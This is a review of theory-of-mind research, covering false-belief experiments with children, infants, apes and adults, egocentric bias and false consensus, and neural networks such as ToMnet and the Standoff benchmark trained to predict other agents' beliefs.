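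The main analysis used 362 conditions that asked about another person's belief. Children answered wrongly more than 80 per cent of the time at 30 months and half the time at 44 months. Each further year multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.94, which gives about 75 per cent right at 56 months. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would score 50 per cent. Children from 48 months did significantly better than that, while children up to 41 months did significantly worse because they consistently made the egocentric error. The younger children had followed the story, since on average 98 per cent of answers to the control questions were correct.

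Children did equally well whether the character was a doll or a real person, and whether the experimenter asked what she would think or say or where she would look. Presenting the move as a trick multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.9, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 66. Removing the object, for example by having somebody eat the chocolate, multiplied them by 2.17, perhaps because no real location then competed with the believed one. Both changes helped about equally at every age, so children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they grew older. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief changes in these years. Bloom and German's objection is still partly valid, because a difficulty common to all versions of the task could produce the same age trend.

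Young children also misreport their own earlier beliefs. In 117 conditions, experimenters asked children what they had thought was in the crayon box before they opened it. The youngest answered "sweets" about as often as they did when asked about another person. What a child knows now can displace what the child believed earlier, so unfamiliarity with other people's minds cannot fully explain the error.

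### Infants who look instead of answering

In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) measured looking time instead of asking the question. Infants tend to look longer at unexpected events. 56 infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box near a yellow one. Each infant then saw one of four sequences.

| What the actor sees | Where the toy ends up | Where she believes it is | Infants look longer if she reaches into |
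|---|---|---|---|
| The toy stays put | Green | Green | Yellow |
| The toy moves to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Nothing; she misses the move to yellow | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| The move to yellow, but not the return to green | Green | Yellow | Green |

Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and paused. In all four cases, infants looked longer when her reach did not fit her belief. If they had expected her to reach into the box that held the toy, the results in the last two rows would have been reversed.

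The infants may have managed this without any idea of belief. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that the infants had linked the actor, the toy and a box in memory, and looked longer at an unfamiliar combination. Or the infants may have known, as a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon considered this rule but preferred to credit infants with an understanding of belief, partly because infants in their other experiments could predict where an actor would search even when she had to infer the toy's location from clues. The groups were also small, with seven infants for each combination of belief and reach.

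Other researchers recorded where toddlers looked before somebody acted. Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where an actor falsely believed an object to be. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) twice failed to replicate this, first with 48 children aged two to three and then with 78 aged 25 months. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of non-verbal test, and neither anticipatory looking nor a test based on interaction with the child reproduced the earlier result.

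Two of the original researchers later worked on *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), which followed the original films and procedure as closely as possible. Only about half of the 160 toddlers looked towards the place where the actor was about to reach, even when predicting this required no thought about her beliefs. The films were therefore a poor way to get toddlers to predict anything, so the failure to replicate is weak evidence about their understanding of false beliefs in particular.

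Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) pointed out that infants could pass some of the tests that did work by tracking only whether a person knows something or is ignorant of it. ManyBabies, a large group of laboratories, decided to test this simpler distinction before testing false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

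In the cartoon, one character chases another through a forked tunnel. The one in front comes out at one end and hides in a box there. While the chaser is inside the tunnel, a viewer who expects it to follow will look at the exit beside that box. By the last of four practice rounds, toddlers spent about 62 per cent of their looking time on the correct exit rather than the wrong one, and adults about 76 per cent, which showed that the cartoon led viewers to anticipate the chaser's exit. In the test round, the hider switched boxes. The chaser either watched the switch or left before the hider first hid and returned after the switch. It then entered the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds. The table gives the approximate share of looking time that went to the exit beside the hider's real location.

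| | Chaser knows | Chaser is ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults clearly took the chaser's knowledge into account. When the chaser was ignorant, they even leaned towards the wrong exit, as if they expected it to make a mistake. Toddlers favoured the real location in both cases and, against all predictions, favoured it more when the chaser was ignorant. An egocentric habit would explain why they looked at the real location, but not why the chaser's ignorance made them do so more. Toddlers' first looks gave hardly any evidence of a difference between the two cases.

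In the thesis *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, Zimmer (2025), a member of the project, thinks the cartoon is a more likely explanation for the result than an inability in the toddlers, because children in their second year do respond to what people know in other experiments. In the cartoon, the chaser stayed away longer when it was ignorant, and the story may have been hard to follow. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review the ManyBabies studies in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* and list the project among those with null or reversed results. They add that testing more infants cannot settle whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion.

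Most of these failures concern anticipatory looking, so they do not directly refute Onishi and Baillargeon, who used a different measure. But they remove much of the support for the wider claim that infants understand false beliefs but cannot say so.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) note that almost all the discouraging laboratory results with apes came from tasks in which the apes had to cooperate with humans, for instance by following a pointing finger. The promising observations from the wild mostly involved competition between apes.

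Brian Hare and his colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees, one dominant and one subordinate, compete for food. The two waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, and each could look into it under a partly raised door. The dominant chimpanzee usually took any food it could see and reach, so the subordinate did best by going for food its rival did not know about. Bennett had suggested an experiment of this kind in 1978.

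*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call, Agnetta and Tomasello, 2000) found that subordinates often got a piece of food when the dominant could not see it and they could. Hare (2006) reports that subordinates preferred the hidden food even when they had to choose before the dominant moved, which suggests that they were not simply waiting to see which way it went. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) then varied what the dominant had seen in the past. Both animals faced two opaque barriers, and the subordinate always watched somebody hide the food behind one of them. It was more likely to approach if the dominant had not watched too. However, *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (Braeuer, Call and Tomasello) found the preference for hidden food in some arrangements of the space but not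 in others.

This contest cannot easily separate ignorance from false belief. The subordinate should go for the food whether the dominant animal never saw it or saw it but missed its being moved. Kaminski and colleagues used another competitive game to separate the two, and tested both chimpanzees and six-year-old children. The children took account of both ignorance and false belief, while the chimpanzees took account only of ignorance. Many researchers concluded that apes track whether others know something, but not what they wrongly believe.

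Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that a subordinate animal needs no idea of seeing or knowing, because it can follow a rule such as "stay away from food if a dominant was facing it when somebody put it there". As the philosopher Marta Halina describes their position, this kind of experiment cannot provide evidence of mindreading even in principle, because an animal must notice where others are facing before it can reason about what they see, and it could always act on where they are facing alone.

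Penn and Povinelli proposed harder experiments. One was a feeding contest with more hiding places and foods of different value, which experimenters would move, swap or replace, sometimes while the dominant animal watched and sometimes while it didn't. A simple avoidance rule would fail in some cases, because the subordinate would need to know where its rival was likely to go. (The Standoff benchmark for neural networks adapts this design.) Povinelli had proposed the other experiment earlier with Jennifer Vonk. It uses two visors that look equally opaque from outside. An ape tries both on and discovers that it can see through only one. If it later treats people differently according to which visor they wear, it must be drawing on its own experience of seeing. Kristin Andrews replied that the visor experiment is open to the same criticism, because an ape might learn only that anyone wearing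 a certain visor fails to react to things.

### Apes watching films

*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) tested chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans using anticipatory looking. The apes sipped juice while watching films of a man quarrelling with somebody in a King Kong costume. In one film King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes. The target, either King Kong or the stone, then moved to the other hiding place. The man saw this move in some versions but not in others. While he was away, the target left the scene completely. When he came back, an eye-tracker recorded which hiding place the ape looked at first.

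In the haystack film, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where the man believed King Kong was. This could be chance, since guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In the box film, 17 of 22 looked first at the box the man believed was the right one, which is much less likely to be chance. Overall, the 29 apes that saw both films favoured the place that matched the man's belief.

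These results show more than tracking ignorance, because an ape that only considered the man ignorant would have no reason to prefer one place. Varying what the man saw also ruled out simple habits such as looking at the last hiding place. But Krupenye and colleagues concede that the apes might have used the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. They think this is unlikely, partly because chimpanzees in an experiment with goggles seemed to use their own experience of looking through a material to judge what a competitor could see.

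The film was also easier for the apes in one way than the Sally–Anne story is for a child. The object had gone, so the ape's own knowledge did not favour either place, and the ape never had to overrule an egocentric answer. Wellman and colleagues found that removing the object helps children too. The basic method used with the apes later proved unreliable with toddlers, and apes have not shown in their choices that they understand false beliefs. The evidence that apes notice ignorance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they represent false beliefs.

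### Adults who know better

Adults have no trouble with the question about Sally. Boaz Keysar and his colleagues wanted to know whether adults still take another person's beliefs into account when they are busy with something else. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000) describes their Director Task, in which two people sit on opposite sides of an upright grid of pigeonholes. One, the director, tells the other, the participant, which objects to move. Panels block the director's view of some pigeonholes, and the participant can see which ones.

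Suppose there are three candles and a panel hides the smallest from the director. If she asks for "the small candle", she must mean the medium one, because it is the smaller of the two she can see. Participants often looked at the smallest candle first, and in almost a quarter of such cases they reached for it.

In *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (2003), Keysar, Lin and Barr made the director's ignorance even more obvious. The participants themselves put an object, such as a roll of tape, into a bag that the director could not see into. The director then asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both people could see, and 71 per cent of the participants tried to move the bag at least once. Many made the same mistake in a second experiment, where they thought the director had a false belief about what was in the bag. All of them could have said what the director knew, but they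 did not always use that knowledge to interpret her words.

Adults can also show traces of the egocentric error when asked directly about a false belief, if the answer is a matter of degree. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told 155 students about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four containers, putting the red one where the blue one was. The students estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew only that the violin was in a different container gave a 23 per cent chance for the red container and 71 per cent for the blue. Those who knew it was in the red container gave 34 per cent for the red and 59 per cent for the blue.

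Knowing the answer did not have this effect when the violin was in the purple container, which stood somewhere Vicki had no reason to look. Birch and Bloom concluded that the curse of knowledge affects adults mainly when they can find a justification for the biased answer. For the red container, the justification could be that Vicki might return to the old position. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with large samples and found a bias in the same direction, but weaker than Birch and Bloom had reported.

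### Expecting others to choose alike

People project their preferences onto others, as well as their knowledge. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students whether they would walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. Both groups thought their own choice was the more common one, which the researchers called the false consensus effect.

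Robyn Dawes (1989) objected that such estimates may be perfectly sensible. Suppose that a student has no idea what share of students would wear the board, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Her own choice is then her only piece of evidence. If *k* out of *n* people she knows about have agreed, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A participant who knows only her own choice should estimate that 2/3 of people would agree if she agreed, and 1/3 if she refused. The average estimates of the two groups were close to this, at 62 and 33 per cent, so the difference between them doesn't prove that participants made a mistake.

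By the same formula, if the student learns that 20 randomly chosen people all agreed, her own choice should hardly affect her estimate. It should be 22/23, or 96 per cent, if she also agreed, and 21/23, or 91 per cent, if she refused. Giving her own choice more weight than this would be a mistake. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, gave people unanimous information of this kind and found that their own answers still biased their estimates. In another experiment, people gave more weight to their own answer than to somebody else's, although each is a sample of one. Dawes's argument therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect.

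Using oneself as evidence about others works better for preferences than for knowledge. A student's willingness to wear a sandwich board is evidence about other students' willingness, because whatever made her willing may affect them too. In the Sally-Anne test, an observer who watched Anne move the marble can't take that as evidence that Sally watched, and already knows that Sally was out of the room.

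### Why people start from themselves

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people start from their own view and adjust it step by step until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Because they stop at the first plausible answer, it is usually too close to their own view. As the theory predicts, people took longer to say that someone else would see something differently than to say that the other person would see it the same way. Time pressure made their answers more egocentric, and rewards for accuracy made them less so.

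Epley, Morewedge and Keysar gave the Director Task to children and their parents. Both were equally quick to look at the object that the director could not see, but the parents moved on to the right one faster. This suggests that people's first guess remains egocentric as they grow up, but they get better at correcting it. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, Wang and Leslie found a similar bias in the eye movements of preschoolers and adults who did not have to answer any question. They argue that attributing one's own belief to others is a rational prior, or sensible first guess, rather than a failure to understand minds.

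Working out another person's view, instead of assuming it matches one's own, is worthwhile only if it prevents enough mistakes to justify the effort. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort and, when the two views differ, always prevents a mistake that would take 10 units of effort to fix. If the views differ in 2 cases out of 100, an observer who always makes the effort uses 100 units to save 20. If they differ in 30 cases, the same effort saves 300. Assuming that others share one's view may therefore be a good use of limited attention in one setting and a poor one in another.

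In conversation, how much effort a person puts into considering the other's view also depends on how much effort the other makes. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, built a model in which speaker and listener each choose how much of this effort to make. When they let people playing the director choose their own words, those who could see that panels hid some objects from them gave more detailed descriptions, in case a hidden object also fitted. The directors in the earlier experiments had followed a script, and their descriptions were less informative than listeners could reasonably expect. Listeners who heard the scripted descriptions made fewer mistakes as the session went on. Some of the errors in the original task may therefore have occurred because listeners relied on the director to be as informative as speakers normally are.

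The two explanations fit together fairly well. Anchoring describes how people reach their answers, and the argument about effort gives a reason why they would do it that way. Both predict that time pressure makes people more egocentric. Their predictions differ when a correction would take almost no effort, as it did for the people who had just read 20 unanimous answers. In that case, the bias looks like a habit people carry over from situations where it works well.

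### What the human results mean for judging machines

The same adult can pass the Sally–Anne test and then try to move the bag in the Director Task. A machine that answers every question about Sally correctly has matched adults at answering questions, but it may not use the same information as well in a task of its own. Adults don't score perfectly on the Director Task, so a perfect score is not the human standard there. To say whether a machine does better or worse than people, researchers need to give people the same items, with the same instructions and a comparable chance to think.

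A total score may not show whether wrong answers come from egocentrism or confusion. Wellman and colleagues could tell the two apart in children because the younger ones scored below chance. In a test with three or more possible answers, researchers have to record which wrong answer a machine gives. They also need cases that involve no false belief, because a machine that fails those may have trouble with the format of the test. Even in such cases, half the toddlers in the 2021 replication did not anticipate the actor's reach.

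The excuses for human egocentrism do not automatically apply to machines. Dawes's argument works because one student resembles another. A language model has read far more than any of its users and often lacks information about their surroundings, so its own knowledge is a poor guide to theirs. The argument from effort applies to a machine only if considering another view takes extra computing time or reduces its reward, which depends on how its developers built and trained it.

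## Neural networks trained in simulated worlds

Researchers who train a neural network in a simulated world choose every case it learns from, so they decide how often the other agents in those cases are mistaken. By contrast, a psychologist who tests a child or an ape knows little about what it has learned from earlier encounters with others.

An observer that predicts from the facts can do well in training if false beliefs are rare, as in the example of the thousand stories about Sally. If the target acts on a false belief in a fraction *q* of cases, ignoring beliefs lowers the observer's accuracy by at most *q*. If *q* is 2 per cent, the observer can score 98 per cent in training and still fail every false-belief test.

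Networks usually learn from probabilities rather than from right and wrong answers, which changes the argument slightly. Suppose that in every case somebody moves an object from an old place to a new one, and that a fraction *q* of targets miss the move and go to the old place. An observer that can't tell who missed the move does best by always giving the new place a probability of 1 − *q* and the old place a probability of *q*. If the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened, its average error is

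−(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) − *q* ln *q*

An observer that tracked beliefs perfectly would have an error of 0, so learning about beliefs can at most reduce a network's error to 0.

| Share of false-belief cases | Accuracy when predicting from the facts | Average error | Part of that error from false-belief cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 0.10 | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.33 | 71% |
| 25% | 75% | 0.56 | 62% |
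| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |

When false beliefs are rare, tracking them improves overall performance only slightly, but they produce most of the error that remains once the network has learned everything else. If 2 per cent of cases involve false beliefs, each of those cases adds 3.9 to the total error, while each ordinary case adds 0.02. A network that trains for long enough may therefore still learn to track beliefs, since a million cases would include 20,000 false beliefs. A network can score well in training and still fail on every false-belief case, but it won't necessarily do so. Much depends on how easily it can tell the two kinds of case apart.

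### Changing the share

Berthiaume, Shultz and Onishi (2013), in *A constructivist connectionist model of transitions on false-belief tasks*, compared two values of this share. Their networks were tiny, with nine inputs and four outputs. Four inputs gave an object's first location, four gave its final location, and one showed whether a person was watching in between. The outputs gave how strongly the network predicted that she would search each location. In 18 of every 21 training cases, she searched where she believed the object was. In the remaining three, she searched each of the other locations once, to reflect that people sometimes forget or get distracted.

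Each network began with direct connections from inputs to outputs. Whenever its error stopped falling, the training program added an intermediate unit. Without these units, a network can only add up contributions, so "she was watching" raises or lowers the prediction for a given box by the same amount whatever else happened. This can't produce the right answers, because watching should raise the prediction for a box if the object ended up there and lower it if the object started there and left.

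In the main experiment, the person was watching in two-thirds of the cases. The networks first predicted that she would always search in the object's real location. After adding intermediate units, they predicted that she would search where she believed the object was, so they went through the same two stages as children. The first stage disappeared when Berthiaume and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds of case. When she hadn't been watching, the networks favoured neither the real location nor the believed one until they had added an intermediate unit. With one such unit, they favoured the believed location.

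The object stayed in place in a quarter of the cases, so the observer had a false belief in 25 per cent of cases in the first version and 37.5 per cent in the second. This fairly small change determined whether the networks passed through an egocentric stage, but they eventually succeeded in both versions. False beliefs were not rare in either version, and a single clean input showed who was watching. A network in a richer world would have to work that out for itself. The learning method also mattered. Networks with a fixed number of units, trained by the more usual backpropagation, learned neither the egocentric answer nor the correct one.

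### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer called ToMnet that had to learn what other agents could see by watching them move. These agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to move around an 11-by-11 board with walls. Each had to step on a star and then reach its favourite of four coloured objects. In the main false-belief experiment, an agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. ToMnet saw the whole board, but its input didn't show how far an agent could see or which object it preferred.

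ToMnet consists of three networks that train together:

- The character network reads records of what the target did in earlier episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers.
- The mental-state network reads what the target has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction network combines these two results with the current board. It predicts the target's next move, the objects it will take and the squares where it will spend its time.

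ToMnet was trained to reduce the error of these predictions across many different targets, then tested on new ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much each part contributed in an experiment with three kinds of target, some of them blind and some without memory. The prediction network alone had an average error of 1.12 on the next move. Adding the mental-state network reduced this to 0.98, adding the character network to 0.86, and adding both to 0.73. When the researchers shuffled the records so that each prediction relied on another target's character and state, the error rose to 2.02, higher than the 1.61 (ln 5) expected from guessing evenly among the five possible moves. ToMnet therefore used information about the specific target.

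To create false beliefs, the researchers gave the four objects a 10 per cent chance of changing places when the target stepped on the star. If the target could not see the swap, its next move stayed the same. In a gridworld version of the Sally–Anne test, they forced the target to walk past its favourite object and on to the star, then swapped the objects. When the object's old position was within two squares, the target could see it and became much less likely to turn back towards it. When the position was further away, the target turned back as it would have without a swap. ToMnet's input included every swap, but it still predicted this pattern.

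The researchers then checked all the swaps that occurred in ordinary test boards. ToMnet again predicted that nearby swaps would change a target's next move more than distant ones. However, the targets' actual reactions stopped sharply at the edge of their view, while the reactions ToMnet predicted faded gradually with distance, so it predicted some reaction to swaps that it could see and the target could not. An egocentric bias would produce this kind of error, but it might also come from a network approximating a sharp boundary with a smooth curve. When ToMnet was trained on targets whose views ranged from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, it inferred from past behaviour roughly how far each one could see, and predicted that the short-sighted ones would miss more swaps.

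When Rabinowitz and colleagues removed the swaps from ToMnet's training, so that no training case had an object moving while the target couldn't see it, the predictions kept the same overall pattern. This result surprised them most, and at first it seems to contradict the argument about the share of false beliefs.

A likely explanation is that the targets knew so little about the board. A 5-by-5 view covers 25 of the 121 squares, so targets often wandered in search of an object that ToMnet could see. An observer that predicted from the whole board would often have wrongly expected them to walk straight to it. Targets also went back to objects they had passed earlier and could no longer see. Even without swaps, training therefore penalized an observer for ignoring what a target had and hadn't seen. The share that matters includes every case in which ignoring the target's knowledge leads to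 a wrong prediction, even if the target has no false belief.

But ToMnet may have learned something simpler than how to model beliefs. Two rules would be enough to predict an agent's moves: distant changes don't affect its next move, and it returns to where it last passed the object it likes. The second resembles the rule about behaviour that might explain the infants' looking times. In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) point out that a network could solve simulated false-belief tests by combining positions and distances, though they have not shown that any particular network did so.

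### What the observer has to predict

Rabinowitz and colleagues also varied what ToMnet had to predict. In an earlier experiment, where the targets could see everything, they plotted the character network's output as points on a plane. The points grouped by the targets' favourite objects even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next move, so it picked up the targets' preferences without needing labels for them.

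ToMnet's predictions of behaviour didn't specify what a target believed, so the researchers trained the targets to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports too. ToMnet could then use a target's movements alone to estimate the probability that the target believed an object was on each of the 121 squares, or gone. It correctly predicted more false beliefs for targets that could see less, again with a gradual boundary. The reports were a separate output of the target's memory and didn't control its movements, so ToMnet was learning to predict what a target would report.

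Real people don't continuously report their beliefs, and nobody could label a belief about every aspect of the world, so later projects have looked for other training signals. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a similar network on intentions that the simulation can label automatically, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game. *MindZero* (2026) uses no labelled mental states. In its gridworld, where a person is trying to bring two coloured blocks together, a planner estimates how likely the person's moves would be under each possible goal. The food-truck model centres on the same calculation, which *MindZero* uses to train a network that can then answer quickly.

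*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) trained a network on what characters believe about the world, then changed only the questions, asking what the characters believe about each other's beliefs. The network scored well above chance on these second-order and third-order questions, though lower than on the first-order ones. The result is weaker evidence that it can reason about nested beliefs if the first-order answer was often also correct for the nested question.

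*Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans* (Nguyen and Gonzalez, 2021) compared a different observer model with people, which Rabinowitz and colleagues had not done with ToMnet. This model stores the episodes it has watched and gives more weight to recent and frequent ones, as theories of human memory suggest. In a similar gridworld, the model and human observers agreed well in their predictions of the moves and goals of the agents they watched.

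### Agents that act on what another sees

ToMnet only watches other agents, but the agent that Labash, Aru and colleagues trained in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) had to use another agent's point of view to get food. The task is based on contests between dominant and subordinate chimpanzees, with the learning agent as the subordinate. It gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 for every step. The dominant doesn't learn, and the simulation applies the penalty directly.

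Here nearly every trial depends on what the dominant sees. An agent that ignored the dominant and always ate the food would win 1,000 points on some trials and lose 1,000 on others, so agents have no easy shortcut like the kind a low *q* allows.

Labash and colleagues tested which form of input makes the task easier. A map-like input gives every position in fixed coordinates. A self-centred input gives positions relative to the agent, so the whole scene turns when the agent turns. (They call the second kind "egocentric", which here refers only to the coordinates, not to the egocentric error.) They first trained networks on labelled examples to classify whether the dominant could see the food. With map-like input, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent after four passes through the training data and was nearly perfect after twenty. With self-centred input, it was only about 83 per cent after twenty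 passes.

When the agents had to move and learn from reward, the order reversed. Their actions, like their vision, could be map-like ("go north") or self-centred ("go forward"). Agents with self-centred vision and actions took the food in 93 per cent of the trials where it was safe and avoided it in 99 per cent of the trials where it was not. With map-like vision and actions, the figures were 78 and 96 per cent. Agents with self-centred vision and map-like actions did worst, taking the food in only 33 per cent of the trials where it was safe.

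Map-like input probably helped the labelled networks because the answer depends on how two other things are positioned relative to each other. But the agent also has to get to the food, and "the food is ahead, so go forward" is easy to learn only if both vision and movement are centred on the agent. A network may therefore work out what another agent sees but still fail to act on it correctly. This fits the failures under map-like vision, which were mostly missed opportunities to eat.

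Labash and colleagues say that the agent probably didn't reconstruct the dominant's view. They call its ability "level 0" perspective-taking, meaning level-1 behaviour that appears only after extensive training on the same task. In *Mind the gap*, Aru and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, use the experiment as their main example of a possible shortcut, in which the agent could simply combine the dominant's position and orientation with the position of the food.

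That rule is always right in this world because there are no obstacles, so the dominant's position and orientation fully determine what it sees. The rule would fail if a wall stood between the dominant and the food, as in the chimpanzee experiments. The task also involves no false beliefs or memories, since the reward depends only on what the dominant can see at the time.

### Tracking who knows what

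In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) put three or four agents on a board with several pieces of information to collect. Every agent has to act, speak and keep track of the others. On each turn, an agent can move one square and share one piece of information it knows. Every agent can see the whole board, but only those on neighbouring squares can hear what it says. An agent earns reward for hearing something new and for telling others something new to them. Once it knows everything, it can go to its own "recharge base" for a large reward, and it then forgets everything it learned from others.

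An agent can therefore see two others meet without hearing what they said. To avoid repeating what somebody already knows, it has to estimate what they told each other. Sclar and colleagues gave some of their agents a table of who knows what, and wrote most of its update rules by hand. An agent marked whatever it said as known to its neighbours, and whatever it heard as known to the speaker's other neighbours too. For conversations out of earshot, agents in one version assumed that the speakers had told each other nothing. In a second, they assumed that each speaker had shared the piece of information that was new to the most listeners. In a third, they used a small network that learned to estimate what was said.

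The best of these agents in each setting earned on average 42 per cent more reward than agents with a general-purpose memory network. Both groups did better than agents with no memory. Agents that received everyone's true knowledge as input usually did better still, earning 127 per cent more than the agents without memory. The learned estimate did no better than the two fixed assumptions, and in some settings it did much worse.

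The remaining gap has more than one cause. In the settings with more pieces of information than agents, a simple script outperformed even the trained agents that were told what every agent actually knew. The script sent all the agents to the middle of the board, where they took turns sharing what they knew and then left to recharge. The trained agents therefore also had trouble planning, even when they were told what the others knew.

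The same problem makes the belief tests hard to interpret. In one, an agent should go right only if it assumes that two others, whom it couldn't hear, exchanged the most useful information. The trained agents generally failed it. But they also failed tests that only required them to track their own knowledge, and on the smaller board even the agents with perfect information failed one of these every time. In another test, of second-order reasoning, the agents that assumed the most useful exchange succeeded in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent for the best untrained agents. Sclar and colleagues suspect that this test was easier because the other agent kept moving, which gave the tested agent something to react to.

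### Rewarding the prediction itself

In most games, a wrong idea of what another agent believes costs something only on the occasions when the outcome turns on it. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made every such mistake cost something. They defined an agent's reward as

*r* = *r*(task) + λ *r*(ToM)

where *r*(ToM) is minus the average error in its predictions of the agents' beliefs, and λ sets how much these predictions count. They call this "second-order" prediction because, unlike psychologists, they include the predicting agent's own belief in the count.

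Each agent has a layer that outputs its beliefs about the world, trained on the true answers from the simulation. To predict what someone else believes, the network adds a learned correction to the agent's own belief. This resembles the theory that people judge what others believe by starting from their own view and then adjusting it.

The game has two green agents, one red adversary and two landmarks, one of which is the target landmark. The green agents get readings that help them identify it, while the red agent can only watch them and guess. The green agents do best if one of them stays close to the target landmark without giving it away. Oguntola and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs from different random starting points:

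| Agents' training | Green agents' reward | Red agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No belief layer | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Belief layer, no extra reward | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Extra reward for the green agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Extra reward for the red agent | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the extra reward during training did better, and its opponent did worse. The green agents sometimes swapped landmarks, and the red agent moved more decisively. But this was one simple game, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They also put the prediction error in the reward so that agents would seek situations where others' beliefs are easy to predict. Some of the improvement may come from this behaviour rather than from a better understanding of mistaken opponents.

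The method requires access to the other agents' beliefs only during training. This access is easy to provide when all the agents are networks with a belief layer. A related method, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), trains an agent to influence the beliefs its opponents form.

*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the players, which provides a richer training signal. The main agent is built on the small open model Qwen3-8B and trains with a copy of itself as a partner. The partner reasons in words before it acts. The program takes ten lists of numbers from the internal activity behind this reasoning, and the main agent learns to produce similar lists from its own point of view, without seeing the partner's reasoning or private information. The main agent gets no reward for playing well.

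In the cooking game Overcooked, this training raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent given its partner's real intention and next action scored 117.7, so the training closed about half the gap. Sivakumaran and colleagues report that it also helped with Sally–Anne-style tests and with direct questions about the partner's beliefs. The training signal comes from a partner identical to the agent, but the improvement in Overcooked carried over to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from a different company.

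### Standoff

None of these projects showed whether a network that handles the kinds of belief in its training cases can also handle new ones. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Standoff*, which turns Penn and Povinelli's proposed feeding contest into a gridworld with five boxes and two treats, one large and one small. The player watches somebody put the treats into boxes and possibly swap them around. An opponent watches too, but a wall sometimes blocks its view. If both choose the same box, the opponent gets what is inside.

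The player should usually take the small treat if the opponent knows where the large one is, and the large treat if it doesn't. In one exception, somebody hides the large treat while the opponent's view is blocked, hides the small one while the opponent watches, and then secretly swaps them. The opponent will go to where it saw the small treat, which is now where the large one is. The player should therefore take the small treat, although the opponent has never seen the large one.

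Michelson and colleagues varied the number and order of such events to get 296 event orderings, then varied the timing and location to produce 47,040 trials. They sorted the trials by whether the opponent had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. This gives nine conditions, or eighteen with matching trials in which the opponent is absent.

Standoff can also run as a reinforcement-learning task, but the published experiments used supervised learning. The network received sequences of five images, each sequence labelled with the correct box. It was an ordinary recurrent network, which carries information from each image to the next, and it had no parts designed to represent beliefs. It reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on the conditions it had trained on. On new conditions, it did well when the best choice was the same as in training and badly otherwise.

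Part of this failure came from unfamiliar sequences of moves rather than from any difficulty with beliefs. When the opponent is absent, the right answer is always the larger treat, yet most networks trained on just one of the opponent-absent conditions did badly on the others.

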